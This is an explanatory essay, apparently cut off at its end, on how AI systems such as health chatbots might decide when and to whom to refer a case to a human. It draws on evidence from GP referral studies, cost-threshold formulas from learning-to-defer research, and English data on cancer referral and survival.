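# When an AI should refer a case to a human, and to whom: the evidence from clinical referral

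## What a referral decision is and how an AI makes one

A referral passes a case, or a question about it, to another person who should take it further. In medicine, the referrer is usually a family doctor (in Britain, a general practitioner, or GP), and the receiver (the person or service that gets the case) is usually a specialist. Researchers have studied for decades which patients doctors refer, how many of those patients needed to be referred, and what happens to the patients they don't refer. AI systems that give advice or act for people now face the same decision, because they need a way to tell which cases they can handle and which a human should take.

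Suppose a person tells a chatbot about a week of headaches. The cause is almost certainly minor. *Earlier diagnosis of patients with brain tumour* (Booth, Summers and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that a new headache with no other symptoms comes from a tumour at 0.1%. But headache is the most common first symptom of a brain tumour, occurring in 23% of cases, and how the pain feels is a poor guide to whether a tumour is causing it.

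The chatbot could simply answer by passing on the advice from the *Headaches* page of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which recommends water, rest and paracetamol or ibuprofen for an ordinary headache.

Or it could ask for more information, such as whether the pain came on suddenly, whether the person has had a head injury in the past three months, or whether the family has noticed a change in memory or personality. The answers can change the decision. Booth and colleagues recommend a test in which the patient names as many animals as possible in one minute. Among people with a suspicious headache and subtle cognitive changes, a score under 17 raises the chance of finding a tumour from 2.8% to more than 5%. The UK threshold for an urgent scan is 3%, so a low score can move a patient from below the threshold to above it.

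A clinician can also keep the case and ask a specialist for advice. GPs in England can do this before referring, or instead of referring, through the service set out in NHS England's *Advice and guidance operational delivery framework for integrated care boards* (2025). Nobody books an appointment, and the clock that measures the patient's wait for treatment does not start. A written exchange of this kind is called an e-consultation. A chatbot could similarly send a summary to a clinician and bring the reply back to the user.

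The chatbot could also advise the person to see a doctor, but the person then has to find one, get an appointment and tell the story again. In a handover, the AI transfers the case. Amazon's Health AI connects users directly to clinicians at One Medical, the company's chain of clinics, by message, by video or in person. Google's Gemini chatbot comes close to a handover. Pennic (2026) reported in *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini* that American adults can now book a doctor's appointment inside the chat. A full handover would also tell the doctor what the person told the chatbot.

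### Whether, how soon, and to whom

The advice to "see a doctor" combines three questions: whether the person needs a referral, how soon, and to whom. Foot, Naylor and Imison (2010) treat these separately, as necessity, timeliness and destination, in *The quality of GP diagnosis and referral*, a literature review for the King's Fund, an English health think tank. A referrer can get one of these right and another wrong.

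How urgently someone with a headache needs care depends on their symptoms. The NHS advises people who regularly get headaches to make a non-urgent GP appointment. It advises people who are also vomiting to ask for an urgent GP appointment or contact 111, the NHS helpline. Anyone whose headache started suddenly and is extremely painful should call an ambulance or go to an emergency department. A chatbot that told this last person to "see a doctor" would be right that they need care, but could delay that care by several days. Rating a case as less urgent than it is is called under-triage, and the opposite error is called over-triage.

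Where a patient should be sent varies just as much. Under the recommendations Booth and colleagues summarise, a patient with a suspicious headache and a change in personality should have a brain scan within two weeks. If the GP cannot tell whether the optic discs at the back of the eye are swollen, the patient should go to an optometrist. If a patient has had a seizure and has other neurological symptoms, the GP should speak to a neurologist or the hospital's acute medical team.

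### Counting right and wrong referrals

Leaving urgency and destination aside, every case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it needed referral and whether it was referred. Suppose 1,000 people bring a complaint to a referrer and 40 of them need referral. The referrer refers 120 people, 24 of whom need it.

| | Needed referral | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 24 | 96 (over-referral) | 120 |
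| Not referred | 16 (under-referral) | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

This table gives three measures. The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of people who needed referral whom the referrer sent on, here 24 of 40, or 60%. The conversion rate, or positive predictive value, is the share of referred people who proved to need referral, 24 of 120, or 20%. Specificity is the share of people who did not need referral whom the referrer did not refer, 864 of 960, or 90%.

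Studies usually count a person as needing referral if the person turns out to have the disease. This makes cases easy to classify, but it counts some sound referrals as errors. Around 6% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer in England lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025), but that doesn't mean the other 94% were mistakes. If 3% is the right risk threshold for a brain scan, then of every 100 people at exactly that risk, 97 will have no tumour, and their doctors will still have been right to send them. Some of those 97 will have another condition. *Direct access CT for suspicion of brain tumour* (Zienius, Chak-Lam and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2,939 head scans that primary care doctors had requested. Only 42 (1.43%) showed a significant tumour, but 559 patients had other findings, and a panel judged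 31% of those clinically significant.

Two separate things determine how the boxes fill. The referral threshold is the level of risk or doubt above which the referrer sends a case on, and where it ought to lie depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral. Selection accuracy is how well the referrer tells cases that need referral from cases that do not, at any given threshold. The same 1,000 people would fare differently under four referrers:

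| Referrer | People sent | Of whom needed it | Detection rate | Conversion rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | 24 | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Lower threshold | 320 | 32 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Better selection accuracy | 120 | 32 | 80% | 27% | 91% |
| Refers everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 4% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold catches eight more people in need but adds 192 needless referrals. Better selection catches the same eight with slightly fewer needless referrals than before. Referring everyone, or indiscriminate deferral, gives a perfect detection rate without any skill, so a high detection rate is little evidence of skill unless one also knows how many people were referred.

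Real practices show the same trade-off. In *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold*, Burton, McLernon and Lee (2017) filled in the table for 5,479 English general practices, using fast-track referrals for suspected cancer. In their model, for every 1,000 patients with cancer, the fifth of practices with the lowest referral rates makes 2,976 fast-track referrals and catches 428 of the cancers that way. The fifth with the highest rates makes 6,151 and catches 506, which is about 41 extra referrals for each extra cancer. Some of the remaining cancers are found through ordinary referrals and emergency admissions. Burton and colleagues could not count all the patients whom GPs were right not to refer, so they estimated that number by assuming that 3% of people with suspicious symptoms have cancer.

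### How a family doctor refers

Foot and colleagues estimate that about one GP consultation in 20 ends in a referral. GPs refer when they feel unable to manage a patient without a specialist, often for several reasons at once: to establish the diagnosis (52% of referrals), for treatment or an operation (48%), for a test the GP cannot order (33%), for advice on management (32%), or for reassurance or a second opinion (17%). The GP writes a letter with the history, the findings and the reason for referring, and responsibility for the patient's care often passes to the specialist. Specialists sometimes send back advice instead of an appointment, so the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, advises GPs in its *GPCE updated guidance on Advice and Guidance* to state clearly when they want a consultation. This system depends on GPs managing most cases themselves. Headache alone comes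 up in 4.4% of primary care consultations, according to *Verbal fluency as a quick and simple tool*, so a GP who referred every headache would nearly double the usual referral rate.

In Britain, patients must see a GP before they can see a specialist, a rule known as gatekeeping. *Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care* (Sripa, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule as a response to a shortage of specialists and a need to control spending. Other countries have no such rule. In China, for example, patients book specialists directly (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Directional AI Advice*). A chatbot is not a gatekeeper in this sense, because a user told to rest can still ring the surgery, whereas a patient whose GP declines to refer them loses the ordinary route to a specialist.

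### Where AI systems face the choice

Health chatbots are the largest case. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and the company trains its models to ask for missing context and to recognise when someone may need professional care. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, so the clinician who would receive a referral is often unavailable. At eleven at night, the person with the headache may have to choose between waiting until morning and going to an emergency department.

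Software that reads scans makes a narrower referral decision. For each image, it can report that it found nothing abnormal or flag the image for a radiologist. It may also reorder the radiologist's queue by urgency. Because a hospital runs the software inside a department, who will receive the case is known in advance.

AI agents that do office work also refer cases, though the case may be a booking problem and the person who receives it may be a receptionist. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes an agent that schedules appointments, writes up clinical notes, assigns billing codes, and escalates to a staff member when a situation requires a human.

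### How an AI's position differs from a doctor's

The evidence on referral comes mostly from doctors, and an AI does not stand where a doctor stands.

GPs have different thresholds for referral. Among the practices that Burton and colleagues studied, 1,091 were statistical outliers for high referral and 928 for low referral, so the more cautious practices partly offset the less cautious ones. A widely used model applies much the same threshold to everyone, and a change to that threshold affects every user at once. If an update led ChatGPT to advise another 1% of its weekly health users to see a doctor, 3 million more people would get that advice each week. GPs in England made 9.3 million referrals to hospital specialists in all of 2008. Many of the 3 million would ignore the advice or would have gone anyway, but a single doctor's change of habit could not affect nearly as many people.

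People also reach a chatbot earlier than they reach a specialist, before any doctor has assessed them, so serious disease is rarer among them. If 100,000 people have a new headache and no other symptom, and 100 of them have a tumour, a chatbot with the 60% detection rate and 90% specificity of the first referrer above would refer 60 people with tumours and 9,990 without. Its conversion rate would be 0.6%, compared with 20% for that referrer. A hospital clinic's conversion rate therefore cannot serve as a target for a chatbot. Booth and colleagues warn that accepting common symptoms such as headache for scanning without a protocol could lengthen waiting lists and so delay diagnosis for the few people who have a tumour.

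A GP can also examine the patient, for example by looking at the optic discs or checking for weakness on one side of the body. GPs can use what Foot and colleagues list as the "test of time", asking the patient to come back and seeing whether the symptom has gone. A chatbot can run the animal-naming test but cannot look into an eye, and if the user closes the window, it often cannot find out whether the headache has gone. With less information, it will either refer more people than a GP would or miss more who need referral. But a chatbot has no other patients waiting, so it can keep asking questions, whereas Foot and colleagues report that GPs sometimes refer because they cannot spend any more time on the consultation.

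Doctors also learn what happened to their patients, because the specialist writes back or the patient returns. Foot and colleagues found feedback from specialists particularly effective at improving referral. A chatbot seldom gets feedback on how a case turned out. Chen and colleagues gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, and could see what happened afterwards only because they matched the chat logs to hospital records. ChatGPT users in the United States can now connect their medical records, which may show the chatbot how an individual's case turned out. But OpenAI does not train its foundation models on those records, so if the chatbot misses a tumour in one user, that user's records will not make it more careful with the next.

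Finally, the consequences of different mistakes fall on different people. Chen and colleagues argue that a developer risks a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a drug that does harm, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. Consistent with that argument, the chatbot in their experiment recommended tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that discussed them, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. This does not prove the motive, since a developer who cared only about patients might also warn more about antibiotics than about blood tests. However, at the time of the experiment, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of their aims. A GP can also be blamed for a missed tumour, but specialists will complain to a GP who refers every headache, whereas the developer of a chatbot that does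 so may never receive a complaint or a bill.

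## Theory: when handing a case over beats answering it

Computer scientists and doctors each arrived at the same rule for when to pass a case on. In computing, it began with machines that classify patterns. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described when such a machine should decline to classify an input instead of guessing, which is now called the reject option. Suppose that declining is c times as bad as making an error, where c is a fixed fraction. Under Chow's rule, the machine should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where c is 0.2. The machine should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above 80%, whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

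DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, apply this reasoning to an AI agent that can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a human. Call the AI's chance of being right p, the cost of an error e, and the cost of the human's time h. If the AI answers, it pays nothing when it is right and e when it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)e. If it refers the case, the cost is always h. Referring is therefore cheaper when h < (1 − p)e, which rearranges to:

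**p < 1 − h/e**

If an error costs 100 and the human's time costs 5, the AI should refer any case on which its chance of being right is below 95%. If an error costs 10, the threshold drops to 50%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state in their Theorem 1 that the only threshold that minimises expected cost is 1 − h/e, where h is the cost of the human's time and e is the cost of an error, provided that the AI accurately estimates its chance of being right.

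DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the human would have chosen, so the human in this model never makes a mistake. This definition makes sense when an assistant picks films for someone, but less sense when the human is a doctor, who can miss a tumour.

### When the human can also be wrong

Suppose the human gets the case wrong with probability r. A referral now costs h for the human's time plus re for the human's expected errors, so the AI should refer when h + re < (1 − p)e, or:

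**p < 1 − h/e − r**

With r at 10%, the threshold in the example falls from 95% to 85%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule, in which the model refers a case when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking the expert. This comparison is the basis of learning to defer, in which developers train a model to decide which cases go to a human. Chow's original rule had no term for how well anyone would handle the rejected inputs.

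Now suppose that four fifths of cases are easy and the AI gets 97% of them right, while it gets only 62% of the hard fifth right. An error still costs 100 and the human's time 5. The average cost per case depends on what the AI refers and on how reliable the human is:

| Policy | Human wrong on 10% of cases | Human never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 10 |
| Refer everything | 15 | 5 |
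| Refer only the hard fifth | 5.4 | 3.4 |

If the AI answers every case, the expected loss is 2.4 from errors on easy cases (0.8 × 0.03 × 100) plus 7.6 from errors on hard ones (0.2 × 0.38 × 100), or 10 in total. Referring the hard cases replaces the 7.6 with 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3, which lowers the total to 5.4.

When the human is wrong on 10% of cases, the same rate as the AI, referring everything is the worst of the three policies because it takes up the human's time without reducing errors overall. Referring only the hard fifth cuts the error rate to 4.4%, because the AI keeps the cases it handles better than the human does.

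When the human is never wrong, referring every case costs half as much as answering every case, and only 1.6 more than referring selectively. A developer whose AI could not tell hard cases from easy ones would therefore do well to have it refer them all. If the human's time cost less than 3 per case, referring every case would be the best policy, because the AI's errors on an easy case cost 3 on average.

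If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the AI should keep the easy cases however high the stakes. An error penalty of 1,000 raises the referral threshold only to 89.5%, and no penalty can raise it past 90%, the human's own accuracy. With a perfect human, the same penalty raises the threshold to 99.5%, so the AI should refer even the easy cases.

All this assumes that the human is equally accurate on easy and hard cases. Suppose the human is instead wrong on 2% of the easy cases and 42% of the hard ones, which is still 10% overall. Referring a hard case then has an expected loss of 47, compared with 38 for answering it, and the policy with the lowest expected loss is to refer nothing. A simulation by Shaikh has a version of this problem. Sending 40% of a small model's tasks to a larger model gave 96.0% accuracy, while sending all of them gave 90.1%. Shaikh warns against giving that lead any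 weight, because the simulated larger model was right 90% of the time however hard the task was. If its accuracy fell on harder tasks, the lead would shrink and could vanish.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) argues that an AI needs to estimate both its own chance of error and the human's on the case at hand. The human's average error rate may change even within a morning. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The human's time also becomes more valuable when specialists are scarce.

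### The threshold in medicine

Doctors usually estimate how likely a disease is, not how likely they are to be right. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds from that probability for deciding whether to treat a patient, and the same argument works for referral. Let B be the benefit of referring someone who has the disease and C the cost of referring someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, a referral brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The doctor should refer when the benefit is larger, which means when:

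**p > C/(B + C)**

This is the perfect-human rule in another form. If a chatbot would recommend rest and paracetamol for a headache, it is wrong only if the person has something serious. A needless referral loses h and a needed one gains e − h, so the threshold C/(B + C) equals h/e. If h is 5 and e is 100, the chatbot should refer when the chance of serious disease is above 5%, or equivalently when its chance of being right is below 95%.

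The threshold also rises when the specialist is fallible. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that sometimes fail. If a referral helps only 80% of the people who have the disease, its benefit falls from B to 0.8B, so the doctor should require a higher risk of disease before referring.

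England's cancer guidance contains a threshold of this kind. *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), bases most of its recommendations for urgent referral on a 3% risk of cancer. Setting C/(B + C) equal to 0.03 gives B/C = 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Referring at 3% but no lower therefore treats a needed referral as doing about 32 times as much good as a needless one does harm. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the same conversion for a threshold of 5%, which implies a ratio of 19. Few recommendations in the previous guidance corresponded to a risk below 5%, so the new threshold implied giving missed cancers about 70% more weight.

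NICE's committee wanted a figure below 5% to improve diagnosis and considered the financial costs and clinical harms of going lower; it did not calculate 3% from a ratio. But its exceptions are roughly what the formula would give. The committee accepted referral at lower levels of risk for children and young people, who have more years of life to lose. It also did not apply the 3% threshold to blood tests and chest X-rays that a GP can order directly, where a needless test costs less than a needless specialist appointment.

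How many more people a lower threshold would refer depends on how many sit just below the current one. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, searched the records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 or over for signs of 11 cancers. Lowering the risk threshold from 3% to 2% would make only 8% more people eligible for urgent investigation, but lowering it to 1% would make 136% more eligible. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the number eligible would rise from 140 to 3,342 per 100,000. An AI that talks to people before they see a doctor encounters many more people at low risk, so a small change in its threshold could have a similar effect.

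A third option is to find out more before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds to allow for this. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, a test is worthwhile because the result could change the decision, as the animal-naming test can for a patient with a suspicious headache.

In Shaikh's simulation, one version of the small model decided whether to pass a task on by comparing doing so immediately with finishing the task alone. It ignored the chance that further work would reveal more about whether it was likely to succeed. This version passed on 68% of tasks, most of them at the very first step, and reached 93.4% accuracy. The version that took that chance into account passed on 40%, reached 96.0% accuracy, and cost less. For a chatbot, asking another question usually takes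 little time, so it should often ask one before it refers a case.

### Moving the threshold and improving selection

Statisticians use a graph called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate a referrer's threshold from their selection accuracy. The vertical axis is the detection rate, and the horizontal axis is the share of people without the disease whom the referrer sends anyway. Referring people at random gives a point on the diagonal from the bottom left, where nobody is referred, to the top right, where everybody is. A referrer with some skill follows a curve that bows above this diagonal. Lowering the threshold moves the referrer up and to the right along the same curve. Better selection accuracy moves the curve towards the top left, where the referrer would catch every case and send nobody needlessly.

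The curve flattens towards the right because a skilled referrer sends the most suspicious cases first, so each further group contains fewer people with the disease. Burton and colleagues' data on English practices show this pattern. Per 1,000 patients with cancer, the second-lowest fifth of practices by referral rate makes 921 more fast-track referrals than the lowest fifth and catches 35 more cancers that way, a conversion rate of 3.8% for the extra referrals. The highest fifth makes 1,138 more referrals than the fifth below it and catches 18 more cancers, a conversion rate of 1.6%.

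Among the fifth of practices that refer the most, 8% of referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, well above a 3% threshold. But that is an average over all their referrals, and changing the threshold adds or removes only the last ones, which lead to a diagnosis much less often. Burton and colleagues estimate that if every practice referred like this fifth, urgent referrals would rise by 36.9%, and an extra 3.3% of all cancers would come through the fast track. The estimate comes from comparing different practices, so it can't show exactly what would happen if one practice lowered its threshold.

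Practices also differ in selection accuracy, though less than in threshold, with 1,205 outliers for accuracy and 2,019 for threshold. The 20% of practices with the most cancer among their patients had both a higher detection rate than the 20% with the least (48.5% against 46.6%) and a higher specificity (89.1% against 85.1%). Moving along a single curve can't produce that pattern, because a gain in one measure always comes with a loss in the other. Burton and colleagues suggest that experience may be one reason for the difference.

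A health service can also choose which patients to refer more accurately by adding a step before referral. When NICE considered suspected oral cancer, its committee found that certain symptoms carried a cancer risk of less than 3%, too low for an urgent referral. It thought the risk could exceed 3% among patients whose symptoms still seemed suspicious after a clinician with more expertise in the mouth had examined them. According to NICE's *January 2020 Surveillance of suspected cancer* (2020), the committee judged that avoiding needless hospital referrals balanced the risk of a short delay, although critics said the extra step delayed patients unnecessarily and could limit access for poorer people.

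The benefit of referral depends on how well the AI identifies hard cases. In the worked example, it identified them perfectly, and the average cost was 5.4 when it referred a fifth of cases to the human who is wrong 10% of the time. If only half of the referred cases are hard, the average cost rises to 8.9. If the AI picks the fifth at random, the average cost is 11, which is more than the cost of answering everything.

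### When the AI misjudges its own accuracy

The rule relies on the AI's estimate of p, its chance of being right, and that estimate can be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's Theorem 2 covers the simplest kind of error, in which the AI overestimates or underestimates p by the same amount on every case. If the AI overestimates p by 10 points and uses a threshold of 85%, it will refer only cases where the true p is below 75%. Under the theorem, expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. A larger bias puts more cases on the wrong side of the threshold, and misplaced cases add more to the expected cost when they are further from the true threshold.

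In the worked example with the fallible human, an AI that overestimates its chance of being right by 25 points would put it at 87% on hard cases instead of 62%. It would then answer every case, for a loss of 10. An AI that underestimates its chance by 15 points would put it at 82% on easy cases and refer every case, for a loss of 15. Underconfidence is more harmful in this example, though the underconfident AI would seem safer to someone who considered only the AI's own errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in most of their tests of real models.

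Smaller biases do no harm in this example, because no cases lie near the threshold. Real cases are more spread out, and *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the threshold. With a 3% cancer threshold, a chatbot that estimates a 4% risk as 2% will fail to refer a patient who should be referred. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes how overestimating risks can make using a model worse than treating nobody, and underestimating them can make it worse than treating everybody.

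Errors are also unlikely to be the same size on every case. Shaikh proves that, however the errors vary, the extra cost per case is at most e times the average gap between the AI's estimate and the best estimate the evidence allows, provided the threshold is in the right place. If e is 100, an average gap of four percentage points adds at most 4 per case.

The most damaging errors are those the AI makes confidently. Shaikh tested these by making some of the small model's failures look exactly like successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also requested help on fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, because the disguised failures showed no sign that it was needed. Changing the threshold can't fix this, since the AI can't distinguish these cases from the ones it gets right.

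An AI can also be well calibrated on average and still be unable to choose which cases to refer. The AI in the worked example is right on 90% of all cases. If it reported a 90% chance of being right every time, its calibration would be perfect, but it would refer every case to the perfect human and none to the fallible one.

One partial remedy is to use more than one threshold. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. They got a better trade-off between misclassifications and rejections by setting a separate threshold for each class of input, and tested the method on remote-sensing images. A chatbot could similarly refer patients more readily for the kinds of complaint it tends to be overconfident about.

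### Disputed costs and harms that people won't trade

The obvious objection is that nobody agrees on the costs. NICE's 3% threshold is an example. *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, a commentary in the GP magazine Pulse, complained that the panel had given no "cogent argument" for the figure. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* acknowledges that the committee settled on it by consensus, and calls the approach pragmatic. Doctors don't seem to follow calculated thresholds closely anyway. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says clinicians have made little use of Pauker and Kassirer's model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors use.

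This is a weakness, but refusing to state the costs doesn't avoid it. Any referrer who sends some cases and keeps others acts as if some ratio of costs were right, and stating the ratio at least lets people argue about it. The dispute may also matter less than it seems, because when an AI sorts cases well, people who disagree widely about costs can still agree about what it should refer. In the worked example with the fallible human, referring only the hard fifth has the lowest total cost as long as the cost of human time is below 28.

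It matters more whose costs are counted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that one person pays for both the errors and the time, and that the costs are fixed and known. A company that had to pay for its AI's errors, but not for the human's time or the human's errors, would in effect set both h and r to zero. Its threshold would be 100%, so its AI would refer every case it was not certain about. In the worked example, that policy would be the cheapest for the company but the most expensive for everybody else.

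Patients also differ in how heavily they weigh the harms of treatment against the harms of disease, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this. If we apply it to referral, a patient who minds a needless hospital investigation twice as much as NICE's 3% threshold implies should have a threshold of about 6%. A chatbot can ask patients about this, though a person who fears hospitals may also underestimate the harm of a missed cancer.

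Some people object to weighing a missed tumour against a specialist's afternoon. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, offer two ways to avoid this comparison. A developer can cap the error rate on the cases the AI answers and have it answer as many as possible within that cap, or fix the share of cases the AI must answer and have it make as few errors on them as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss from answering.

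But a cap on the AI's errors doesn't limit the human's. Suppose a regulator required the AI in the worked example to be right on 99% of the cases it answers. It can't reach 99% even on the easy cases, so it would have to refer everything. With the fallible human, the overall error rate would then be 10%, compared with 4.4% if the AI referred only the hard fifth. Anyone who thinks missed tumours must never be traded against time should therefore cap the combined errors of the AI and the human.

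A referral may be valuable even if it doesn't change the answer, as when a GP refers a patient for reassurance. We can include this in the formula by subtracting the value of reassurance from the cost of the human's time. In the example with the fallible human, reassurance would have to be worth more than 12, over twice the cost of the human's time, to justify referring the easy cases. Its value could also be negative, since Moore and colleagues note that lowering the threshold might make patients more anxious.

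Accountability is harder to fit into this comparison between referring a case and answering it. Someone may want a human to make the decision so that a person can explain it and answer for it. Shaikh proposes logging the AI's estimated chance of being right, which would let people check later why it kept a case. This provides some of the explanation without a referral, but it leaves no person who can apologise to the patient or lose their licence over the decision. If a society decides that a human must answer for certain decisions, the AI should refer all of them and apply the comparison only to the rest. Even then, a human who has to approve every case without time to read it will add little judgement, despite being named as the decision-maker.

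## Observational studies: referral rates and patient outcomes

The formulas for a referral threshold take the benefit of referral as given. The strongest evidence about the size of that benefit comes from England, where since 2000 GPs have been able to send patients with possible signs of cancer to a specialist, who should see them within two weeks. Some practices use this fast-track route far more than others. If referring more people helps, cancer patients at the practices that use it most should live longer.

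### Survival at high- and low-referring practices

Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*, tested this on 215,284 people from 8,049 practices who had a cancer diagnosis or first treatment in 2009. Over the next four years, 91,620 of them died. For each practice, the researchers calculated the detection rate, the conversion rate, and the number of urgent referrals relative to the number expected from the practice's size and its patients' age and sex. They then divided the patients into thirds on each measure and compared death rates, adjusting for age, sex and type of cancer.

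The results are hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups. A ratio of 1.05 means that a group's death rate was 5% higher than that of the middle third.

| Measure of the practice | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referrals relative to expected | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Detection rate | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conversion rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

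Combining the first two measures widened the difference between practices. The hazard ratio was 1.07 in the low-use group (practices that were low on both measures, or low on one and middling on the other) and 0.96 in the high-use group (practices that were high on both). The low-use group had 37% of the patients and the high-use group had 16%. After four years, 52% of patients in the low-use group had died, compared with 49% in the middle group and 47% in the high-use group. Møller and colleagues estimate that about 2,400 more patients in the low-use group might have been alive by then if their practices had referred like the middle group.

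The conversion rate was not associated with survival, even among the tenth of patients whose practices had the highest rates or the tenth whose practices had the lowest. A high conversion rate can come from good judgement, which should help patients, or from waiting until a cancer is obvious, which should hurt them. Both seem to happen, since conversion in these data tended to be high where detection was high, but also where GPs referred few people. The two effects may roughly cancel out, which would explain the lack of an association.

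Møller and colleagues counted every cancer patient at each practice, however the cancer was found. Comparing urgently referred patients with everyone else could have made urgent referral look harmful even if it helped, because GPs refer the most obviously ill people fastest, and those people often have advanced disease.

Researchers later repeated the analysis on 1.4 million people diagnosed between 2011 and 2015, measuring each practice's referrals over five years instead of one. Patients at the highest-referring fifth of practices had a 4% lower hazard of death than those at the lowest-referring fifth. The hazard ratio was 0.95 for colorectal and lung cancer, 0.96 for breast cancer and 0.88 for prostate cancer. Conversion again had no association with mortality.

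In the 2009 data, patients in the highest-referring third had a hazard about 8% lower than those in the lowest third (0.97 against 1.05). The later, larger analysis found a difference in the same direction but of only 4%, even though it compared fifths, which should differ more than thirds. About 45% of the patients in that analysis died during follow-up, so a 4% lower hazard means roughly 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 cancer patients.

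The larger analysis also had information on stage, meaning how far a cancer has grown or spread. Patients at high-referring practices were less likely to be diagnosed at a late stage, except with colorectal cancer. Adjusting for stage removed about half of the difference in mortality, as one would expect if referral works partly by catching cancers earlier. However, a third of the patients had no recorded stage, and for colorectal cancer, earlier stage can't explain why patients at high-referring practices lived longer.

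### Explanations other than better care

Patients can appear to live longer only because their doctors found the cancer sooner. Suppose a woman will die of a tumour in June whatever anyone does. If she is diagnosed in January, she survives for five months after diagnosis, and if she is diagnosed in March, she survives for three. The earlier diagnosis adds two months to her recorded survival without lengthening her life. Statisticians call those two months lead time.

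Lead time alone probably can't account for the 2009 result. Møller and colleagues cite an estimate that England's 2005 referral guidelines shortened the time to diagnosis by 5.4 days on average. After the first year of their study, about 37 patients died per day, so diagnosing everyone 5.4 days sooner would move about 200 deaths, or 0.1% of patients, past the four-year mark. Lead time could produce the three-percentage-point gap between the low-use and middle groups only if diagnosis came about six months sooner.

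Prostate cancer may be different. It often grows slowly, and a blood test can reveal it long before it causes symptoms, so testing could bring the diagnosis forward by years. It also had the strongest association in the larger analysis. Some of the tumours that extra referrals uncover would never have harmed the patient. Finding one raises the practice's survival rate without preventing a death, and because such tumours are usually at an early stage, it also raises the proportion of cancers diagnosed early. Both analyses counted deaths among people with a cancer diagnosis. Counting cancer deaths among everyone registered at a practice would avoid both this problem and that of lead time.

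High-referring practices may also have other characteristics that help patients, which would confound the comparison. Mendonca, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between general practice characteristics with use of urgent referrals*, studied about 7,200 practices. Patients' age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation explained 32% of the variation in urgent referral rates, and characteristics of the practice and its doctors explained 19%. After adjustment for the other factors, a practice whose doctors averaged 41 years old would make 24.1 urgent referrals a year per 1,000 patients, compared with 19.1 where they averaged 57. Single-doctor practices referred 11% less than others.

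Younger doctors in larger teams might also order tests more promptly or keep better track of patients whose symptoms persist. Møller and colleagues adjusted for patients' income and got much the same result, but they had no measure of the general quality of care. They also couldn't observe what would have happened to any one patient under a different referral decision. They found that patients at practices that refer more live longer, but some of these patients reached hospital through an emergency department without any referral.

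A better test would be to make practices refer more and see what changes. A national initiative in England for earlier cancer diagnosis came close to this. By March 2013, 2,495 practices had taken up at least one of its activities, according to *Assessing the impact of an English national initiative for early cancer diagnosis*. Their urgent referrals rose significantly more than those of other practices, but changes in their conversion rates, detection rates and emergency diagnoses did not differ significantly from those elsewhere. The practices that took part were larger and less likely to serve deprived areas, so this wasn't a fair experiment either, but the results don't support the idea that encouraging referral is enough to improve diagnosis.

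### What the extra referrals find

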